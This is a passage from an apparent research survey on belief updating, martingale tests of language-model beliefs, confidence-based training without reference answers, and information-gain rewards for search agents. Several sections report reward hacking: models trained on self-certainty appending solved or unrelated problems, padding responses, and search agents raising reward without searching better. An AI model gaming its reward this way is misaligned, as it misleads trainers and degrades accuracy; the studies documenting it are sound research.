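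The system revises its model only after collecting real evidence. Before each result, it commits to a prediction from an alternative model. It then divides the probability that these predictions gave to all the results so far by the highest probability that the current model can give them under any setting of its parameters. It rejects the first model when this ratio reaches 40. If that model is right, the ratio has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, for the same reason that the agent seeking 95% confidence in a false hypothesis has at most a 1 in 19 chance of succeeding. Later models face higher thresholds, which keep the total risk of rejecting a correct model at or below 5%. This limit holds whichever experiments the system chooses and whenever it stops.

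Ma and colleagues tested the method on 400 simulated physical systems, with up to 32 experiments on each. They counted a success only when a method recovered the exact mechanism.

| Method | Exact mechanism recovered | Average experiments used | Models fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose experiments on which the candidates disagree | 57.75% | 28.7 | 41 |
| Start with a much larger fixed set of mechanisms | 77.0% | 26.8 | 422 |
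| Use the same rejection test, but choose edits and experiments separately | 79.5% | 21.6 | 68 |
| Choose edits and experiments together | 89.5% | 18.7 | 46 |

The comparison with separate choices is the most informative, because both methods use the same rejection test. The system's advantage of ten percentage points had a 95% interval of 6.5 to 13.75. When Ma and colleagues let the system refit its parameters for each experiment, recovery fell to 70.5%, which supports their argument for shared parameters. Without practice on 2,000 similar problems with known answers, the system recovered only 78.8%, no better than choosing separately. The trained system also did better than separate choices on outside collections of equations, recovering 69.8% of the 63 systems in ODEBench, compared with 57.1%.

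The method can propose only edits that its designers gave it the means to express. Ma and colleagues also tested it on a further 200 simulated systems with mechanisms outside that range, such as sudden switches and long-lasting memory effects. It correctly reported that its options were insufficient in 88% of these cases, and accepted a false model in 5.5%. An agent that can recognise that none of its theories works is much safer than one that keeps refining θ, but it still needs someone to supply the missing idea. All the tests also used systems on which experiments are easy to run and repeat.

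### Information gain that runs out too soon

Information gain can also mislead an agent about when to stop exploring. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse agents that score each action by its expected reward plus a multiple of its expected information gain. After N tries of an action, the information gain from another try shrinks as 1/N, but the typical error in the agent's estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. In the earlier example, after 100 runs of Experiment A, the next run has an expected information gain of 0.007 bits, while the estimate of θ is typically off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. After 10,000 runs, the gain is a hundred times smaller, but the error is only ten times smaller.

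If early bad luck makes the best action look worse than another, the information bonus soon becomes too small to make up the difference, so the agent stops trying the best action and never corrects its estimate. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that if the weight on information does not grow with the number of episodes, a greedy agent can abandon the best action with a probability that does not shrink over time. Its total loss of reward then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

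They correct this by using the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. They call this calibration, by which they mean putting the bonus on the same scale as the error rather than matching stated probabilities to frequencies. The total loss then grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. If the rewards are fixed, the agent could get a guarantee at least as good by counting how often it has tried each action. The corrected bonus has an advantage over methods tailored to a particular reward when someone sets new goals after seeing the agent's data, because the bonus doesn't depend on the goal.

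The correction does not repair a faulty model. The square-root guarantee assumes that situations the agent treats as one are alike in their rewards and consequences. If they are not, the agent may lose some reward in every episode, however well it explores.

An agent that learns its own categories may never notice that they miss a distinction it needs. Suppose two rooms require opposite actions, but the agent labels both of them "room" and judges its labels by how well it can predict the next one. It always predicts "room" correctly, so its prediction loss is zero, but it keeps choosing the wrong action in one of the rooms. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the data such an agent generates may never refute its categories. They recommend judging every set of categories by how well it predicts future reward, because merging the two rooms would then produce errors the agent could detect.

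## Language models whose beliefs drift predictably

A language model's design does not make it update as an exact Bayesian. Researchers have tested how close models come by checking whether an onlooker could predict the direction in which their beliefs move. The tests have repeatedly found predictable drift, but its direction varies. Models tend to move further towards their first view when they reason without new data, and to change their beliefs too much when they receive a series of experimental results.

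### Predictions from invented data

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. This is called in-context learning, and several researchers had proposed that it approximates Bayesian inference. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this idea with the martingale property.

They give the example of a headache drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported their results. A company could ask a model to predict the next patient's result directly. Or it could have the model invent results for other patients first, add them to the prompt, and then ask for the same prediction. Everything the model knows about the drug is in its training and the 50 real results, so the invented ones should make no difference on average. For any result z and any number of steps k,

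P(next result is z | data) = P(result k steps ahead is z | data)

If the average prediction changes, the model has drawn a conclusion about patients from its own output. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

In their simplest experiment, they showed six models 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, had each model continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of an exact Bayesian. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

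Small errors can add up over long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each step has a 22% chance of making one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations. They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they were given more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given only a few tosses.

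These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and the tasks were deliberately artificial. The results rule out exact Bayesian updating in these models but do not show which way a model's beliefs drift when it thinks about an ordinary question.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift while models reasoned step by step, a method known as chain of thought. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of earlier and later beliefs:

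change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.06 more, on average, than a belief of 0.2. He et al. call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because high beliefs rise relative to low ones. A negative slope means high beliefs fall relative to low ones, as happens when a reasoner has to retreat from overconfident positions.

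A rational reasoner has a slope of zero, but this isn't proof of rationality, because a model that raised every belief by 0.05 or never changed its mind would also have a slope of zero.

The experiments covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast events listed on the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned either by chain of thought or by debating a copy of itself. It received either no special instructions, instructions to question its own views, or instructions to argue only for what it already believed.

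With chain of thought, this made 54 set-ups. The slope was positive in 51 of them and statistically significant in 48 of those 51. The table also includes the average slopes for debate, calculated from the published results.

| Domain | Average slope, chain of thought | Positive slopes, chain of thought | Average slope, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 |
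| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 |

The 0.086 for paper review is the average absolute slope. With signs included, the average is about 0.057. All three negative slopes came from models instructed to argue only for their existing belief, where negative slopes would be least expected.

He and colleagues conclude from a regression over all the set-ups that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages support this for forecasting and ChangeMyView, but not for paper review. Telling the models to question their own views hardly helped, since the average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. DeepSeek R1 drifted least.

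A positive slope could come from sound reasoning that corrects an irrational first belief. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on claims that careful thought would show to be 90% likely. If it then thinks carefully, its beliefs will rise predictably and become more accurate. On average, the models' beliefs did move slightly closer to the truth.

To find out whether drift is harmful, He and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy. In forecasting by chain of thought, set-ups with a slope near zero had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Set-ups with a slope of around 0.04 scored above 0.25, which is worse. The relationship remained after they controlled for differences between models, prompts and ways of reasoning. It is a correlation between set-ups, although they call it causal. They did not find it in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are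 a noisy standard of truth.

The score may also partly reflect how far a one-sided argument persuades a reader. GPT-4o acted as judge, reading each chain of reasoning and giving a probability after every step. Its instructions asked for its own assessment as an independent observer, including its belief before the first step. Other judge models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. This agreement makes a quirk of GPT-4o unlikely, but the same argument could have persuaded all the raters.

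### Overreaction to experimental results

He and colleagues gave the models no new evidence while the models reasoned. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* examined what happens when evidence keeps arriving. Five newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) planned experiments on seven datasets, including ones on proteins, chemical reactions and solar-cell materials. In one task, a model had 50 experiments to find the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions for a reaction. It chose five at a time and saw the results before choosing again.

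A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning that preceded each choice and gave every option, such as a particular solvent, a probability of belonging to the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures correlated at 0.76. They left out one dataset, on mixtures of metals, because they could not reliably assign beliefs to its options.

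On the other six, the models overreacted. The slopes were negative, and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Every model did this, whether the prompt used real chemical names, generic labels or an abstract puzzle about cars and trees. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones.

The negative slopes could arise because the models gave too much weight to new results or because they were overconfident before the results arrived. For example, suppose an agent is right to give a claim a probability of 0.8, then uses a test that is right 60% of the time but treats it as right 95% of the time. The probability it gives the claim falls to 0.63 on average. An agent that starts with too high a probability but weighs the test correctly also lowers it on average. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation for the first round, when the models had only their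 background knowledge.

A model that overreacts on average can also be stubborn about particular options. In the reaction task, the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was the obscure CgMe-PPh. With the real names in the prompt, GPT-5.4 used it in 5.6% of its experiments and the much better-known X-Phos in 63.3%. When the prompt disguised the task as an abstract puzzle, the figures were 48.5% and 12.3%. In a fifth of its attempts with real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh in its reasoning. A low probability that never changes adds nothing to either measure of drift, so the tests rule out beliefs that keep moving further towards the model's first view but not beliefs that never change.

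### Noise that looks like irrationality

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* shows that errors in the judge's readings distort the slope. If the judge reads a belief of 0.70 as 0.75, it is unlikely to make the same error next time, so the belief will seem to fall even if it hasn't changed. Similarly, a reading that is too low will be followed by an apparent rise. Both effects make the slope more negative.

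If the errors are independent of each other and of the true beliefs, with variance σ², the measured slope is

M = [Cov(change, belief) − σ²] / [Var(belief) + σ²]

where the covariance and variance are those of the true beliefs. For an exact Bayesian the covariance is zero, so the measured slope is below zero and the agent seems to overreact. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.05, the measured slope is −0.059. Noise also adds 2σ² to the squared movement at each step, which again looks like overreaction.

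The correction uses the reading from one step earlier. Call the readings b₁, b₂ and b₃. The measured change from b₂ to b₃ contains the errors in both of those readings, but not the error in b₁. The corrected slope is therefore

M = Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁)

Since the error in b₁ is unrelated to the others, it drops out of both covariances. The researchers tested the correction on simulated exact Bayesians with noise added to their beliefs. The average slope was −0.035 before the correction. The correction brought it to 0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero. The language models' slopes remained negative after the correction, so independent noise does not explain their overreaction.

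He and colleagues did not correct for noise, but independent errors would have lowered their measured slopes, so this noise could have hidden entrenchment but not created it. With the same standard deviations as before, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.10. For debates about forecasts, where the measured slopes were slightly negative, the true slopes could even be positive.

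The size of this effect is unknown. In the earlier study, GPT-4o rated all the steps of a chain in one pass, so an error in one rating may well have carried over to the next. An error that is the same in both ratings cancels out of the change in belief and distorts the slope less. The correction doesn't help if a one-sided argument sways the judge more and more, because the resulting errors are not independent of the reasoning.

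### Stubborn without data, jumpy with it

Both results could be right, because the researchers tested different situations. In the first, a model read only the question and its own reasoning, while in the second it received new measurements in every round. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* presents its findings as complementing the earlier ones in this way.

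The difference need not come from using newer models. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both tendencies in the same models (Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview). The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed. A Bayesian would weigh advice by its reliability, whether or not it agreed with their answer.

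One possible explanation is that models give too much weight to whatever text is in front of them. During unaided reasoning, that text is mostly the model's own argument for its first view, which the model treats as further support. During a series of experiments, the text is a list of recent results. The biochemical experiments offer some evidence that models give too much weight to such lists. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning, yet kept choosing combinations close to those already listed in the prompt. Telling them to consider the whole range of options did not change how widely they explored. When the researchers removed the list and let the models learn from the results only through a statistical tool, the models became much more willing to try options about which little was known.

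That experiment measured choices rather than beliefs, so it does not prove that the list caused the overreaction. A more direct test would measure the same models' beliefs between steps of reasoning and between rounds of data, using the same judge and noise correction.

### Training a model to agree with its later answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions, which removed the need for a judge. A model gives each possible answer a probability before choosing one, so they could read its beliefs directly. They asked models the same question up to 100 times in a row, instructing them to make every answer independent but leaving the earlier answers in view.

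The answers add nothing to what the model knows about the question, so its average probabilities should be the same at every position in the list. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, which becomes more informative as the list grows. They acknowledge that the mechanism is not fully clear, and that steady averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

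They tried two ways of removing the early drift. One was to ask the question separately up to five times and put those "seed" answers at the start of the list. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its predictions for early answers matched its average predictions for later ones. Each update held the later prediction fixed and moved the earlier one towards it.

Kim and colleagues prove that small differences between these predictions guarantee a small drift. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions for any two positions is at most ε (in natural logarithms), no answer's probability can shift by more than √(ε/2) on average. An ε of 0.02 therefore limits the shift to 0.1. The proof assumes that training keeps the divergence within ε for every pair of positions, but Kim and colleagues trained only on pairs at most five answers apart.

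Both methods reduced drift on three sets of questions, and fine-tuning reduced it more. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on OLMo 3, a model of about the same size. Repeated answering without seeds lowered Llama's accuracy on the CommonsenseQA questions to 50%, from 78% when it answered once in the normal way. Five seed answers restored accuracy to 78%, and fine-tuning with five seeds gave 77%.

The next table shows Llama's average log loss, in natural logarithms. Giving every option the same probability would give a loss of 1.39 on the first two sets and 1.61 on the third.

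| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 5.49 | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 1.27 | 1.28 | 0.79 |

Ordinary answers had a higher loss on all three sets than giving every answer equal probability, because the model was sometimes almost certain of a wrong answer. All the other methods had a lower loss than ordinary answers. Fine-tuning produced the least drift, but its loss was higher than that of seeds alone on two of the three sets. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift doesn't guarantee better calibration, and they warn that their method stabilises false beliefs as well as true ones. The training never uses the correct answers, so a model that gave the same wrong answer with certainty every time would meet the training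 objective perfectly.

### What drift would earn

None of these studies rewarded a model for changing its beliefs. The calculations below show what their findings would mean if a designer did so and measured the reward by the fall in the model's own entropy.

Suppose a model's beliefs drift away from 0.5 with a slope of 0.1, close to the average on ChangeMyView. The 0.5 is an assumption, since the point from which beliefs drift depends on the regression's constant as well as its slope. A belief of 0.7 then moves to 0.72 after one step of reasoning. Its entropy falls from 0.881 to 0.855 bits, so the model receives a reward of about 0.026 bits without any evidence. If 0.7 was the calibrated probability, the model's true expected log loss has risen by 0.001 bits.

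The drift compounds because each step increases the belief's distance from 0.5 by 10%. After five steps the belief is 0.82, and the model has earned 0.21 bits while its true expected loss has risen by 0.06 bits. If the model could choose between reasoning at length and looking up a weak piece of evidence, the reward could favour reasoning. Training on this reward would also reinforce whatever habits of argument made the slope steep.

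Overreaction would also inflate the reward, as overrating a test does. If the designer rewarded squared movement instead, the excess reward would equal the excess movement measured in the biochemical experiments.

Removing the drift would not make the reward safe, because a model can satisfy the martingale property and still update on its own output. For example, a model could start with one imaginary vote for "yes" and one for "no", answer at random in proportion to the votes, and count each answer as another vote. After the first answer, its probability for "yes" is either 2/3 or 1/3, with an average of 0.5. The direction of the change is unpredictable, and the Martingale Score is zero. But the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.918 in both cases. If the model continues indefinitely, it learns nothing about the question but can expect to earn 0.28 bits in total, about as much as from one real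 test that is right 80% of the time.

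## Language models trained on their own confidence

Several research teams now train language models without reference answers, rewarding a model for being certain of its output or for agreeing with itself. This is much like counting its own random answers as votes, which an exact Bayesian would not do. The approach is attractive because reference answers are expensive, and for some problems nobody has them. The models often become more accurate at first, but with longer training, most of the small models tested became very confident and much less accurate.

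### Rewards for certainty and agreement

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At step t, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, pₜ, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same problem, the algorithm scores them, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more probable. Normally a response scores 1 if it ends in the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Confidence training uses the same algorithm but scores responses by the model's own confidence.

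In the table, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response, H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Score of a response |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U‖pₜ) |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) |
| Trajectory entropy | (1/T) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common in the group, otherwise 0 |

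*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely ones. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.99 bits and an entropy of 0.24 bits. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give a self-certainty of 3.48 bits and an entropy of 1.02 bits. Self-certainty is higher in the second case, even though the probability is split almost evenly between two tokens, because the other two are less likely.

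The trajectory-entropy reward is the log probability of a response divided by its length. It gets its name because the log probability, averaged over many responses, is minus the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses.

None of the four certainty rewards is a proper scoring rule. The majority vote looks more like a test against a correct answer, but the model supplies that answer itself.

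### A model's own answers as evidence

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, D the question together with everything the model learned in training, and S a set of responses that the model samples. The model produces S from D and some random numbers that have nothing to do with Y, so

P(S | Y, D) = P(S | D), and therefore P(Y | D, S) = P(Y | D)

The responses are equally probable whichever answer is correct, so an exact Bayesian would gain nothing from reading them.

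Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work out what happens to a model that overlooks this. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. While the model only watches, seeing the expert open box 1 rightly convinces it that the prize is there. Then the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by opening each box half the time. If it interprets its own choice of box 1 as it would the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

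P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize and measures a gain of one bit, but it will find the frog half the time. The average belief stays at ½, as it did for the agent that overrated its test, so the average does not reveal the error.

The expert's choice was evidence because, unlike the model's, it depended on where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's actions as interventions, a term from the theory of causation. They leave the probability of the action out of Bayes' rule, so choosing a box leaves the belief at ½, and the model learns only from what it finds inside.

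In another simulation, a model chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own random pick as the expert's, its odds on that machine, compared with any other, rise by a factor of 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3, so they end up doubled. The model's belief that it has found the best machine rises from 20% to 33% after a failure, when it should have fallen to 8%. In two of three simulated runs, a model that made this mistake settled on a bad machine. When the model treated its picks as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

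Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to text. What people write is evidence of intentions and knowledge that a language model can't observe directly, but the model's own output adds no such evidence. If that output is added to its training data, retraining on the data only confirms the model's biases. The error is small when outside observations reveal the hidden facts, and disappears when no facts are hidden.

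Confidence training changes a model's parameters rather than its beliefs within one conversation, so it is not the same calculation. But a majority-vote reward treats the model's own answer as if it came from someone who knew. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive its effect when the designer also penalises the model, with weight β, for moving away from its current behaviour. Let p be the proportion of responses that give the majority answer. The model that does best under this combined objective gives that answer with probability

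p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Bayes' rule would give the same update for evidence that is e^(1/β) times as probable if the majority answer is right as if it is wrong. With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 0.6 to 0.80 after one vote and to 0.92 after a second, although the model has received no evidence.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes some progress. They also trained a model on single problems, sampling 1,024 responses at each step. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps.

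### What confidence training can bring out

Greater certainty can make a model more accurate even when the certainty is unjustified and worsens its log loss. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, both calibrated, and answers by sampling from these probabilities. It is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If training raises its probability for A to 0.99, it will be right about 60% of the time, but its expected log loss will rise from 0.97 bits to 2.67 because it is now almost certain of an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

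A language model's most common answer also can't be known until the model has generated many responses, because each response follows one line of reasoning. Generating them is computation rather than observation, like working out a digit of π, and it can reveal something the model's parameters already imply. Selecting confident responses can help in the same way if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

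Zhao and colleagues tested self-certainty on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, using 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on two standard sets of test problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% |
| Self-certainty, 10 steps | 81.1% | 61.8% |
| Reference answers, 10 steps | 75.8% | 59.6% |
| Self-certainty, full run | 79.2% | 61.2% |
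| Majority vote, full run | 82.0% | 63.6% |
| Reference answers, full run | 82.6% | 63.6% |

The model trained on self-certainty was ahead of the one trained with reference answers after ten steps, but it had improved no further by the end and finished slightly behind. Training on self-certainty also carried over better to programming, raising accuracy on LiveCodeBench problems from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with reference answers left it at 8.5%.

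Part of the improvement came from learning to respond in a usable form. When Zhao and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B problems in a chat format, it at first produced repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After self-certainty training it scored 71.1%. It can hardly have learned that much arithmetic from training on such output, so it must already have had most of the ability.

He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-entropy reward. They checked the model's default answer, which it gives when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 cases that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model just became more confident. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the two successes, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even while the default answer was wrong, so the reward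 could reinforce correct responses.

The effect on other problems was less predictable. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. That improvement can't have come from the content of the answers it was practising.

Better reasoning doesn't require lower entropy either. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model on mathematics with reference answers. Its entropy fell sharply, and it became more confident in both right and wrong responses, while the gap in confidence between them shrank. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose more when they added a term that kept entropy near its starting level. Rewarding low entropy therefore rewards something that often accompanies learning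 but isn't needed for it.

### How the gains end

The results for Intuitor came from a short training run, a single pass through the problems. Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to raise its average certainty by adding a problem it had already solved to the end of its response. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model scored itself with its current parameters, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents such exploitation.

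Results from longer training contradict that conclusion. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same method, model and problems but continued for 300 steps, or about six passes. Accuracy rose quickly in the first pass and later collapsed, as the model learned to append unrelated questions to its responses. By the end, the model scored 1.1% on GSM8K, down from 68.6% before training, and 12.4% on MATH500, down from 57.8%. Training for the same number of steps with reference answers raised the scores to 84.6% and 67.2%. The self-certainty reward did not fall with accuracy, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a designer without reference answers could not have detected the collapse from the reward.

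Ghimire and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on harder problems, with mixed results. Its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 46.6% on GSM8K but rose from 61.4% to 69.8% on MATH500 and from 12.1% to 36.8% on Minerva Math. The Minerva Math score was slightly above the 34.2% reached with reference answers.

The type of failure depends on the reward. He et al. compared all five rewards in the first table on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuning the settings separately for each reward.

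Sequence probability made responses too short, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each scores 0.37, while one of 10 tokens at 0.95 each scores 0.60. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because they average over tokens and a model can improve its score by padding. If it adds 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 bits each to 100 tokens with an average of 1 bit, the average drops to 0.11 bits. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded slowly and did not collapse within one pass. But even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

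Their theorem does not predict a collapse. A model that always gave its original majority answers would keep the accuracy of those answers. But the theorem treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In one extreme test, He and colleagues took a single set of votes on 1,024 problems and updated the model 1,024 times to match it. The model came to agree with the votes completely, and its accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

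Over 600 steps, training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse, but training on 32 or 128 did not. Accuracy on other problems improved even when the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing how it reasons elsewhere. This is supported by the fact that its output moved only about half as far from the original model's with 32 problems as with 512.

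Jin, Zhao and colleagues found a faster decline in programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 problems, using self-certainty, the two entropy measures, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens as rewards. For comparison, they trained another copy with correctness rewards, which depend on whether the program passes tests.

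| | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Correctness rewards, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning-related tokens | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |

With the token-entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that correctness rewards reached by step 100, but then fell. With self-certainty, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Some other runs ended with responses that filled nearly all of the 8,192 tokens allowed and an entropy close to zero.

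Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, so it predicted correctness less well than before. Zhao and colleagues had reported the opposite for mathematics, where self-certainty best distinguished correct from incorrect responses in the model trained on self-certainty. The results may differ because of the subject or how far the training had gone.

Jin and colleagues also trained the same model with random rewards and a longer response limit. The model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% under the best certainty reward, so the confidence signal itself may have contributed little. In the Intuitor experiments, however, random rewards made training collapse.

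The one clear exception was Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, where training on self-certainty reached 41.5% and training on correctness rewards reached 34.6%. The lead lasted to the end of training. The two methods performed equally well on a newer set of programming problems, and correctness rewards did slightly better on mathematics. The run lasted only 105 steps, so it does not show that a more capable model avoids collapse indefinitely.

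Starting with confidence training and then switching to correctness rewards brought no advantage. After 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 with correctness rewards, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as with correctness rewards from the start. A model trained for 105 steps on self-certainty recovered only to 12.0%. Low entropy makes recovery harder because the model's responses to a problem are so similar that the algorithm has few differences to learn from. Still, a model trained for 105 steps on the token-entropy reward recovered to 14.8%.

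### Predicting the collapse and trying to prevent it

He and colleagues propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the number of steps a model can be trained with majority votes before its "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the rate at which the votes give the same reward as the reference answers would. With settings chosen to speed up the failure, seven models from three families lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with reference answers. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the ordinary training.

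The test has limits as an early warning. Seven models are a small sample, and a designer learns how long confidence training lasts only by running it until it fails. A designer would also need at least some reference answers to see the collapse, because He and colleagues define reward accuracy as a comparison with them, though they list the absence of such answers as an advantage. Entropy before training is not a good substitute, because in both the Qwen and Llama families the base model started with higher entropy than a version fine-tuned on examples but collapsed sooner.

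*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), the newest attempt at a repair, still uses an internal reward. Instead of averaging a response's self-certainty, it ranks the certainty scores within each response, compares them level by level with those of other responses to the same problem, and uses a vote to assign a reward of 1 or 0. The method outperformed earlier internal rewards and can select better among the model's responses, but it adds no information about which are right because every comparison uses the model's own probabilities.

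Another option is to have the model check its own answers on problems where checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions. After about 200 steps, its judgments became less accurate as it learned to exploit them, but they then recovered. Accuracy on the puzzles kept rising, with one model improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking a sum is again computation, so the result depends on the arithmetic, not on how confidently the model wrote the solution.

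In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. Ghimire and colleagues add some of this evidence by having a separate model judge each step of the reasoning. After six passes with both this judge and self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B scored 82.3% on GSM8K and 63.6% on MATH500, close to the results with reference answers. The judge can supply knowledge that the model in training lacks, but the training still fails wherever the judge accepts bad reasoning.

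## Search agents paid for information gain

When reference answers are available, which confidence training doesn't require, designers can use information gain to find out which steps of a long task helped. Since 2025, several teams have done this with search agents, which are language models that answer questions by searching over several rounds. The teams reward each round for making the reference answer more probable. An agent then gets no reward for confidence in a wrong answer, but the probability still comes from a language model, and some agents learned to raise their reward without searching better.

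### One score for a whole search

A search agent works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search engine and receives a few documents. In the last turn it writes its answer. Training makes the agent more or less likely to write what it wrote, and leaves out the text of the documents.

The usual reward compares the final answer with the reference answer. Under GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, the agent learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that every attempt failed on about 58% of questions at the first training step and on 10% at step 200.

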